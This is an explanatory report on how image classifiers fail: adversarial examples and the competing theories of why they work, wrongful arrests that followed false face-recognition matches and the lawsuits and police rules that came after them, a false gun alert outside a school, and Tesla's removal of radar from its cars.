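Suppose that photographs of cats carried a faint texture one brightness step above average, and photographs of dogs had the same texture one step below. A classifier could use the texture to tell them apart, but an attacker who could change each pixel by two steps could turn one into the other. The definitions in the paper make this precise for two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is a number computed from the image *x*, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

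E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over all images. The feature is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the correct label, but an attacker can alter the input so that the feature indicates the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, including non-robust ones.

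To show that such features exist in real photographs, the researchers trained a classifier on images that looked wrongly labelled. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. For each training photograph, such as a dog, they chose a target label, such as "cat".
3. They altered the pixels very slightly until the classifier labelled the photograph "cat". A person would still see a dog.
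4. They stored the altered photograph under the label "cat". After they had done this throughout the collection, the labels looked wrong to a human.
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this collection alone.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3% of ordinary photographs right when the researchers had chosen the target labels at random. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, it should have done little better than guessing, which gets 10% right. In a harder version, the researchers always replaced one category with the same other one, so that every photograph of a dog, for instance, was labelled "cat". A classifier that learned what dogs look like from that collection would call real dogs cats. The classifier trained on it still got 43.7% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% for one trained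 on the original collection. The faint alterations must therefore have contained information about the target category that also applied to real photographs.

This may also explain why attacks often work on more than one model. Networks trained on similar pictures learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features in one network is likely to do so in another. In the researchers' tests, attacks on the original classifier most often fooled the network designs that had learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

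The experiment doesn't show that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite a researcher who built adversarial examples that don't use such features, and another who found that a little visible information leaked into the randomly labelled collection. The leak is a weaker objection to the version with fixed swaps, where any visible information would have pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the features are useful in any general sense.

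### Superposition

A more recent explanation is that the weakness comes from how a network stores information. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow, like the embedding of a face. Many researchers think that a feature such as "has fur" corresponds to one direction of the arrow. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it may need to represent thousands of features. It can fit them in by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which researchers call superposition.

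The overlap means that one feature can partly activate another. If *aᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and **v**ᵢ is its direction, with length 1, the network's reading for feature *j* is

*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ*(**v**ⱼ · **v**ᵢ), summed over all the other features *i*

where the second part is interference. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 other features. If an ordinary picture of a dog strongly activates five of them, each with a strength of 1, the interference is 0.25, which the network can ignore. An attacker who raises all 200 by just 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real cat would. Goodfellow's linear explanation also relied on many tiny changes adding up, but it did not say which changes would matter most. Here the overlaps determine them.

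Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on very small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness reduces superposition, and only indirectly. They trained a second network to break each layer's activity into separate features, which worked more accurately on robust versions of ResNet18. They take this as a sign of less superposition, though another property of robust networks could explain the result.

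Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that the weakness disappeared from their miniature networks when every category had its own dimension. None of the 1,000 attacks they tried at each strength succeeded. When there were fewer dimensions than categories, attacks worked and closely followed the pattern of overlaps between features. Attacks transferred to another network 98% of the time when the data forced both networks to arrange their features in the same way, and 5% of the time when the data allowed different arrangements.

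The evidence from realistic classifiers is more limited. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the other categories, with a correlation of 0.89. But the compression reduced the network's ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. With ten dimensions for the ten categories, the correlation was only 0.16. The group concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary.

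### Where the explanations conflict

Retraining a model from a different random start helps to separate these explanations, because they predict different results.

| Explanation | Prediction for a retrained copy | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut learning | It makes the same mistakes, if the data favour one shortcut | Data in which the shortcut fails |
| Underspecification | It scores the same on ordinary tests but differently in new conditions | Tests and training that check for the behaviour needed in use |
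| Non-robust features | Attacks on the first copy usually fool it | Training that discourages those features |
| Superposition | Attacks fool it to the extent that both copies arrange their features alike | Fewer overlapping features |

D'Amour's results on pixelated images fit both of the first two rows, since all the copies lost a lot of accuracy but in varying amounts. A training set could favour a shortcut and still produce copies that rely on it to different degrees.

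Researchers disagree more sharply about why deliberate attacks work. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the attacks' success to faint, useful patterns that really exist in the photographs. Stevinson and colleagues reply that a feature may be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on what its direction overlaps with. The mislabelled photographs don't settle the question. Gorton and Lewis argue that the alterations activated overlapping combinations of features that were useful in themselves, so a new classifier could learn from them even if superposition is the cause. The miniature networks show that superposition can create a weakness without deceptive patterns in the data, since every input was real evidence for its category. We don't know whether it causes most of the weakness in full-sized classifiers. Gorton and Lewis think it might, while Stevinson's group expects several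 causes whose importance varies with the model and the attack.

Neither account does much to explain why a classifier fails on an upside-down school bus. The bus's visible features have changed completely, and the simplest explanation is that the training set contained very few upside-down buses. Resistance to attacks may not help with natural changes either, so developers shouldn't expect a defence against one kind of failure to fix the other. Recht's group included one attack-resistant model in a parallel test with CIFAR-10, and it lost about as much accuracy on new pictures as an ordinary model with the same original score would have. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single model.

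### Remedies and their costs

The main defence against deliberate attack is still adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expressed it as a contest between an attacker and the network:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The inner part finds the change δ that most increases the loss *J* on an image, without changing any number in the image by more than ε. The outer part adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that loss, averaged over the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training software approximates the answer by taking several small steps, each like the step in the gradient sign method, and pulling the image back whenever it goes beyond the ε limit.

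This is slow because each step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training update, so training with ten steps per image takes roughly 11 times as long. To save computing, *Generalist++* (2025) used three steps on ImageNet. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In the same paper, a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training got 64.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, about 12 points below D'Amour's copies, although the two groups' training differed in other ways too. The paper's own method recovered 1.5 points.

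Both explanations of deliberate attacks predict that making a network more robust will reduce its accuracy somewhat. The network has to give up features that help it on ordinary pictures if Ilyas and colleagues are right, or store fewer features if superposition is the main cause. The trade-off does not apply to every task, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial case in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

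More varied training data can reduce natural failures if it varies in the right ways. Alcorn's group added the misread poses of their 30 objects to AlexNet's training images, and the network's error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same categories, which it had not trained on, the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned how particular objects look from all sides, which helped little with another bus or lorry. Training on many more objects might have fixed this, but a developer also has to think of each kind of variation before collecting examples of it.

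A system can instead try to detect that an input is unfamiliar and decline to classify it. The simplest method is to reject any answer whose score is too low. In the pose experiment, the median confidence was 0.41 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, so a threshold between them would have removed many errors, along with some correct answers. It would still have missed errors made with high confidence. Before its extra training, AlexNet gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence for 48% of the poses of those seven objects. The system may also reject ordinary scenes, and even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many frames, as with false braking.

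Giving no answer also suits some uses better than others. If a face search returns nothing, the police lose a lead, but a car whose classifier gives no answer for an overturned lorry still has to avoid hitting it. Alcorn and colleagues make this point and argue that the car needs to estimate at least some of the unknown object's properties. Size, distance and speed would be enough for braking, and other sensors may be able to measure them without identifying the object.

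A calibrated system reports a probability that matches how often it is right, and other software or a person can act on that probability. A developer can check the match only on images already collected, and D'Amour's eye-disease models show that it can fail with a new camera. A system could also treat disagreement between several models as a sign of unfamiliar input. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of the images in the ordinary ImageNet test and 51% of those in ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows objects in varied settings and positions. The system would have to run several networks instead of one, and it would get no warning when all of them made the same mistake.

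### Has scale solved the problem?

Larger models trained on more pictures handle natural changes in their inputs much better. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with Big Transfer, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. Big Transfer's advantage was far greater on unfamiliar pictures than on the ordinary test.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Big Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
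| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |

Big Transfer still got about half the images wrong in most of these tests, and its copies varied more on them than on the ordinary test.

Newer results suggest that the amount of training data only partly explains how often models fail on unfamiliar inputs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 models, including vision-language models, which learn by matching pictures to captions. On ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise and similar damage, one model trained on ImageNet alone failed 39.3% of the time. The lowest failure rate was 9.6%, for a model that had learned from 142 million pictures without labels or captions. A vision-language model trained on about two billion pictures failed 37.5% of the time,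 only slightly less than one trained on 400 million (38.4%). Three other models trained on the same 142 million pictures failed between 11.4% and 28.3% of the time, so the data cannot explain the whole difference. Network size and training method probably matter too.

Deliberate attacks remain a much harder problem. Gorton and Lewis (2025) still describe adversarial examples as a weakness of essentially all neural networks. Researchers usually measure resistance with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it the most widely trusted test and uses it to compare methods on a mid-sized network. One method published in 2026 classified 86.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 48.1% under AutoAttack. On a version with 100 categories, the figures were 61.1% and 22.1%. These are not records,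 and the paper claims better results under attack for its own method, but they show that an attacker can still greatly reduce the accuracy of a network trained to resist.

For ImageNet, the usual limit allows an attacker to change each pixel value by up to 4/255, or four brightness steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took most of its classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack at this limit. Its scores for the four main models come from a random sample of 1,000 images. The margin of error is about ±3 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, so small differences between such scores mean little. A high score would also not show that a car could read the stop sign from the 2017 sticker experiment, because black and white stickers change the pixels they cover by far more than four steps.

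## 2020–2026: False matches and false alarms lead to arrests

Unlike a classifier, which can leave an unfamiliar picture unlabelled, a face search without a threshold always returns somebody. A police officer then decides what to do with the result. According to the ACLU of Florida, police in the United States had arrested 15 people by the summer of 2026 after a face search wrongly matched them. Usually, people made further mistakes after the false match.

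### A line-up built around a lookalike

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a shoplifting he had nothing to do with, and held him for about 30 hours. They had run a face search that returned Williams, put his photograph in a line-up, and shown the line-up to a witness. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this "a rigged lineup".

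A photo line-up shows the suspect among several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If a fingerprint led the police to an innocent suspect, he has no particular reason to look like the culprit, so a witness who picks him out provides independent evidence. A face search, however, selects people because they look like the culprit, so an innocent man it finds among millions of photographs will probably resemble the culprit more than any filler does. The witness may then choose him for the same reason the software did. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from a later case in Florida, adds that police choose the fillers to resemble the suspect, so the fillers resemble the culprit only indirectly.

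A line-up changes the odds that the suspect is guilty according to

odds after the pick = odds before × P(pick if guilty) / P(pick if innocent)

Suppose, using invented rates, that a suspect has a 5% chance of being the culprit before the line-up, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they pick an innocent suspect only 5% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 12 and raises the chance of guilt to 39%. If they would pick an innocent suspect 40% of the time because the suspect looks like the culprit, a pick multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the chance to 7%. An officer who treats the second pick like the first will be far too confident. According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the false match from a set of photographs in more than half of the 15 known cases.

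Williams sued in 2021. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, he alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that Detroit had no policy on face recognition when police ran the search. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) includes a police statement that general policies on technology and identification had guided officers at the time. The city settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and to change its rules. It did not admit liability, and the allegation about the detective never went to trial.

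### Robert Dillon

The fullest account of how a picture led to someone being jailed comes from one side of a lawsuit. Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, represented by the ACLU, is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the Jacksonville sheriff. The arrest and the dropped charges are on record, and the complaint quotes police notes and the warrant. His lawyers allege the rest, some of it "upon information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but can't yet prove it.

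Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer watched the security footage and photographed the computer screen with his phone. The photographs showed the man's face at low resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that police searched with these photographs rather than a copy of the video, and that screen glare and colour distortion made a poor image worse.

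The investigator, Scott O'Connell, found no match in booking photographs or the local sex offender register, so he sent the pictures to nearby agencies. According to his notes, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied on 15 December that a face recognition program had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. That figure is a similarity score, not a probability of guilt. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not mention the picture's poor quality, the length of the candidate list or the other candidates' scores, which would have left O'Connell with nothing to compare the score with.

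It isn't clear which software produced the score. When the ACLU of Florida announced the suit in June 2026, it named the statewide system run by the Pinellas County sheriff, which held over 38.5 million images in 2022. July's amended complaint no longer lists that sheriff as a defendant and refers only to "an FRT database". Without the algorithm's name, nobody can look up how it performed in tests.

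O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. As Dillon remembers it, the officer said he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced. Dillon told him that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell left the call out of his file.

In January another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, but nobody showed any to the girl. The manager saw them first one at a time and then all together, which let her compare them with one another as well as with her memory. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure" of Dillon. More than two months had passed, and she had been busy on the night of the incident and had not seen or heard all of the man's exchange with the girl.

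The police had other evidence, or could have asked for it.

| Lead | What police did with it, according to the complaint | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| The manager said the man was a regular customer | Left it out of the warrant application | Dillon lived about five hours away |
| The man collected food he had apparently ordered by phone or online | Never asked for the order record | A name, phone number or payment card |
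| The man had visited several times before | Never looked at older footage | A better picture of him |
| Dillon described his scar | Never compared it with the footage | Whether the faces differed |
| Number-plate cameras recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days | Left it out of the warrant application | That he was probably elsewhere |

The plate search is the weakest evidence, because Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car and cameras don't cover every road. The manager's remark is much stronger, because few people are regulars at a fast-food restaurant 300 miles from home. O'Connell knew where Dillon lived.

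According to the complaint, the investigation then stopped for six months. On 31 July 2024, O'Connell applied for a warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's choice and pointing out that both had identified the same man. A judge signed the warrant the next day, and on 26 August a deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. He spent the night in custody and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* reports that Dillon's lawyer had given prosecutors evidence that he was at work on the day in question.

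Afterwards, each agency said the decision belonged to someone else. One of the Jacksonville sheriff's sergeants had supplied the match. The sheriff said that if anyone offered him a face recognition match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. Jacksonville Beach police said only the State Attorney's Office decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. The Pinellas sheriff's office said the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely solely on the search.

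A strict threshold might have prevented the arrest, and better software might have given Dillon a lower score. But the match would have done Dillon little harm if O'Connell had checked it against what the manager had already told him.

### Arrests in Tennessee, Nevada and Jacksonville

Angela Lipps was babysitting her four grandchildren in Tennessee when police arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025. Face recognition had linked her to frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Lungu and Johnson (2026), in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, write that she spent five months in jail before her release on Christmas Eve. Jalil Richardson of North Carolina spent nearly three months in custody after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office relied on a false match in a car theft case. He lost his job, his home and custody of his children, according to the ACLU of Florida.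 Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Both lived in a different state from the police who wanted them, which seems to have lengthened their detention rather than raised doubts about the match.

In September 2023, face recognition at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, wrongly matched Jason Killinger with a man whom the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying a Nevada driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer, Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest and use fingerprints to establish the man's identity. Jager suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's licensing department, which he apparently thought more likely than a false match. A local newspaper reported that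 the software had rated the match 100% certain.

Killinger's lawyers say that Jager took full responsibility under oath in January 2026, and agreed that such an arrest needed corroboration and that this one had none. A Reno detective also concluded that the arrest was wrongful. She was ordered not to write a report about it, according to court records described in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The casino has settled with Killinger. His claim against the city and his broader allegation that Reno police have made thousands of unlawful arrests this way are still pending.

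The lawsuit has also produced rare testimony about false alarms from a system in daily use. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of its alerts were false. A former guard put the figure closer to 50% and described up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%. Neither figure comes from a controlled test, and they are too far apart for both to be right. Even a 10% rate is too high to justify an arrest on the alert alone. Jager said that he had arrested people on the casino's matches up to hundreds of times. If nothing else filtered out the errors, 100 such arrests would include 10 of the wrong person at the director's rate and 50 at the guard's.

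A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the case of Nick, a supermarket assistant manager in Jacksonville. Somebody took his photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer who was posing as a 13-year-old girl. Face recognition software correctly identified Nick as the man in the photographs, but police did not check whether he had sent them. Deputies arrested him at work. He spent a night in jail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, and the case cost his family $45,000 before the charges were dropped.

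### Why the counts differ and nobody knows the error rate

In June 2026, Reason reported that the ACLU had counted at least 14 people arrested since 2019. The ACLU of Florida said 15 at about the same time. The complaint names 14, including Dillon but not Killinger. Killinger is probably the fifteenth, because the ACLU of Florida lists Nevada among the states with known cases.

Any such count depends on which cases it includes. The complaint also describes Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale after a face recognition search with a poor photograph. Lynch maintained that the match was false but could not get the evidence he needed to challenge it. The complaint does not mention Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested on a Kentucky warrant, or a man named Perryman, who sued over his arrest in Minnesota. Nick's arrest would count as one that followed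 a careless use of face recognition, but not as a false match.

Cases also take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma arrested in June 2021, and the press first reported it in April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis became public more than three years after it happened. Any current count will miss some recent arrests, and it will never include people who did not learn that software had matched them. In several cases, police left the facial recognition search out of their sworn statements, which can keep defendants from learning about the search and challenging it.

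Calculating an error rate per search requires the number of searches, which few police forces publish. Detroit does, and *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down* (Lengel, 2026) reports figures that imply about 100 searches in 2023. In February of that year, partly because of face recognition, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. If the search in her case also took place in 2023, the city had one known wrongful arrest in about 100 searches, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly one in 4,000 to one in 18. Choosing a year with a known case biases this estimate upward, and any unknown cases would bias it downward. The estimate also excludes false matches that officers noticed and discarded.

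### A gun alert outside a school

Object detectors have caused police stops too. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 17-year-old in the Baltimore area, was sitting outside his high school after football practice when a camera system reported that he had a gun. According to Lungu and Johnson, police arrived within moments, drew their weapons, made Allen kneel, and handcuffed him during a search that turned up a crumpled Doritos bag.

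Investigators have time to check a face match. O'Connell had more than eight months between the match and the arrest. Any human check of a gun alert at a school has to happen in seconds or minutes, and the person doing it knows that dismissing a real gun could lead to deaths. The same risk is a reason to set a low detection threshold, which produces more false alarms.

Real guns outside schools are also rare compared with the hours of video that the cameras record. Suppose a school district has 1,000 cameras and each raises one false alarm every 1,000 days. Staff will get about one false alarm a day, so if a real gun appears once a year, about one alert in 366 will be genuine. These numbers are invented, and a supplier could argue that its own system does far better. Even so, a rate measured on test images isn't enough, because a school would need to know how many alerts it will get in a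 year and how many will be real.

Lungu and Johnson blame the encounter on both the misidentification and the human decisions that followed, and argue that people treat a probability as a certainty once a machine has raised an alarm. But officers who hear "possible gun" have to take it seriously, so it is better for someone to check the image before calling the police, when they can look at it without facing the person in it. That reviewer would need to see the image as well as the alert, and have the authority to cancel the response.

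### "Only a lead"

Police and vendors respond to these cases by saying that a match is just a lead and that officers misused it. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, warns customers that its results are indicative and should serve only as investigative leads. Nearly every supplier's user agreement has a similar reminder, often in capitals, according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*.

A murder case in Cleveland shows why police want such leads. After a man was killed in the street in February 2024, police obtained footage from a nearby shop and had a state agency run a face recognition search with Clearview's software. It returned several possible matches, including a 23-year-old named Qeyeon Tolbert. When police searched his home, they found a gun that they say was the murder weapon. If they are right, the software led them towards the right man. But they had not told the judge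 who issued the search warrant about the face recognition, and a trial judge ruled the evidence inadmissible for that reason. Prosecutors appealed, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*.

Neither one case nor New York's count of arrests can show how often searches help. Still, software that performs so well on clear photographs has probably identified some culprits whom police would otherwise have missed. A fair estimate of the benefit would compare solved cases in which police used a search with similar cases in which they did not, and subtract the arrests of innocent people.

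But the written warnings have often failed. Jacksonville Beach police had an order describing results from the statewide system as "strictly investigative leads". In Kentucky, the police department that had Osorio arrested told its officers that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. A training manual in Hennepin County, Minnesota, prohibited staff from using face recognition to positively identify anyone, but Perryman alleged that an employee did so anyway.

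All of these cases went wrong, so they don't show how often officers obey the warnings. When an officer checks a match and drops it, no lawsuit follows. The evidence from Reno is more worrying on this point, because Jager described arrests based on the casino's matches as normal practice and the city had no policy on the technology.

The wording of the warnings may be part of the problem. The Jacksonville Beach order directed officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" but, according to the ACLU, gave no guidance on how to reach one. An officer could reasonably think that a photo line-up would be enough. A second look at the faces may not catch the error either. The ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% among professional facial examiners in simulated searches, and patrol officers have less training.

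### Detroit's rules after the settlement

Detroit's rules are much more specific. They are part of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), under which the court can enforce them for four years. The table compares them with the Jacksonville Beach order as the ACLU describes it.

| Question | Jacksonville Beach, 2022 | Detroit, 2024 |
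|---|---|---|
| Is a match enough for an arrest? | No | No |
| Is a match plus a line-up enough? | No guidance | No |
| Who checks the picture? | No guidance | An examiner, who must reject an unsuitable one |
| Who approves the lead? | No guidance | A second examiner and a supervisor |
| What goes with a warrant request? | No guidance | A report with the picture, its faults and a warning |

Detroit officers may run a face recognition search only with a still image, and only when investigating a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or serious home invasion. They can't hold a line-up based on a match alone and must have independent evidence. In the line-up, they must use a different photograph from the one the software returned, show the pictures one at a time, and not tell the witness about the search. The officer running the line-up must not know which person is the suspect,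 and the witness must have seen the crime. Officers who break the face recognition rules can be fired.

The report on each match must also state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database, which helps in checking the match. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the search returned only one, that match may be due more to a shadow or an angle than to his face.

Under these rules, police could not have arrested Dillon on the evidence they had. They could not have run the search at all, because luring a child is not on the list of crimes. But they would also have lost a possible way of finding the man who approached the girl.

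Detroit police ran 28 facial recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, when the total was 91% lower than in 2023. Biometric Update reports that all nine concerned Black males and only one produced a lead. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no searches that broke policy that year, though this is the department's own count. An ACLU lawyer told BridgeDetroit that the stricter rules were working as intended but that police should run no searches at all. The department says it has finished the audit of past cases that the settlement required.

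The limit on types of crime probably did not cause the fall, because it was already in the department's first policy in 2019. A more likely cause is that officers now need independent evidence before they can use a match, and an officer who has such evidence may not need the search. The extra forms may also discourage officers from running searches that would have helped. The numbers alone don't show which of these explanations is right, or whether the fall left any violent crimes unsolved.

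Few other places go as far. According to the ACLU, Indiana also prohibits arrests based only on a match and a line-up, and at least 20 jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition altogether. But a ban on one force can be easy to get around. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. When another agency runs the search, the person who makes the arrest is not the person who saw the candidate list. This also happened in Dillon's case, although no ban was involved.

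### The Kentucky ruling

In August 2024, a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and the bank's camera recorded his face clearly. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the footage through face recognition. The search returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was Osorio's and swore that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools".

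In images from the court file, the two men have different heads, haircuts, features and complexions, and share little beyond being Black with facial hair. A careful look at the two photographs might have prevented the error, which happened despite a good picture. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in custody until 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska when the other man presented the cheque.

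Osorio sued Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to end the case in the detective's favour. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), citing Reuters, quotes him as writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law, and argued that no earlier case had barred relying solely on face recognition. Meredith answered that some violations are too obvious to need a precedent. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by and then tells a court that he used "investigative tools". Meredith said that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but that trusting either without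 question is much the same in principle.

Because the case was at an early stage, Meredith had to assume that the facts in Osorio's complaint were true, and he said that Kilmer could still obtain immunity if the evidence showed otherwise. He set a scheduling hearing for 19 November. A federal trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and other plaintiffs have been less successful. A judge in Michigan found Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer who prepared the warrant (Insurance Journal, 2025). In Minnesota, Perryman's claim against the county failed partly because one arrest was not enough to show a custom of misusing the technology (Minnesota Lawyer, 2023).

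A written warning can count for or against a defendant. Meredith held the Florence policy against Kilmer because it had put him on notice that a match was not enough. In Minnesota, the county's manual prohibited what Perryman complained of, and the court would not treat a single breach as evidence that the county intended its staff to ignore the manual.

Much of the Kentucky ruling also depends on what Kilmer left out of the warrant application. A valid-looking warrant normally defeats a false-arrest claim, unless the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge, through statements or omissions, and the judge would not otherwise have issued it. Kilmer allegedly hid the face recognition search from the court and had nothing else linking Osorio to the bank. O'Connell, however, told the judge about the 93% match and had a witness who picked Dillon out. Dillon's lawyers therefore have the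 harder task of arguing that the line-up only repeated the software's error and that the judge would have refused the warrant if O'Connell had disclosed everything he knew.

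## 2021–2026: Camera-only driving at crash scenes and in poor visibility

A driver whose car fails to detect a parked fire engine has seconds to react, whereas the investigator in Robert Dillon's case had months to check the software's answer. In May 2021 Tesla began to remove the front-facing radar from its new cars, relying on cameras to detect such obstacles, and it dropped its ultrasonic sensors the following year. It also switched off the radar in older cars. Tesla has since faced questions about whether cameras are enough and whether the car can detect when they are not.

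### The argument over radar

According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla engineers reportedly warned Elon Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, but he overruled them. Musk later told Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, that the cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that a car using both would be less safe than one using cameras alone. He accepted that adding high-resolution radar would be better than using cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. Lambert pointed him to some existing high-resolution radars, but Musk did not respond on that point.

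Musk's complaint about noise has something to it. The radar at Delray Beach, for instance, could not distinguish a crossing trailer from a sign by its speed. But whether a noisy sensor helps or hurts depends on how much weight the software gives it. Suppose the camera and the radar each estimate the distance to the car ahead, with independent errors of typical size σ_c and σ_r. If the software takes a weighted average, with a share *w* for the camera, the typical error of the result is

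error = √(*w*²σ_c² + (1 − *w*)²σ_r²)

which is smallest when *w* = σ_r² / (σ_c² + σ_r²). The table uses invented errors, in metres.

| Conditions | Camera alone | Radar alone | Equal weights | Best weights for clear air | Best weights for fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 4.7 |
| Fog | 20 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 19.2 | 4.9 |

In clear air, radar hardly improves the estimate even with the best weights, and with equal weights it makes the error two and a half times as large. That is Musk's argument. In fog, radar cuts the error from 20 metres to about 5, but only if the software has recognised the fog and changed the weights. If it carries on with the weights for clear air, the radar is almost useless. A second sensor therefore doesn't remove the need to detect a blinded camera. (The example concerns distances to a car that both sensors have found. It leaves out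 radar's worst fault, which is reporting obstacles that aren't there.)

Dropping radar also had an advantage, because Tesla's emergency braking had required camera and radar to agree, and at Delray Beach they never did. With the invented rates used earlier for a side-on trailer, a camera alone detects 40% of trailers, compared with 8% when both sensors must agree, but it also brakes for 20 times as many overhead signs.

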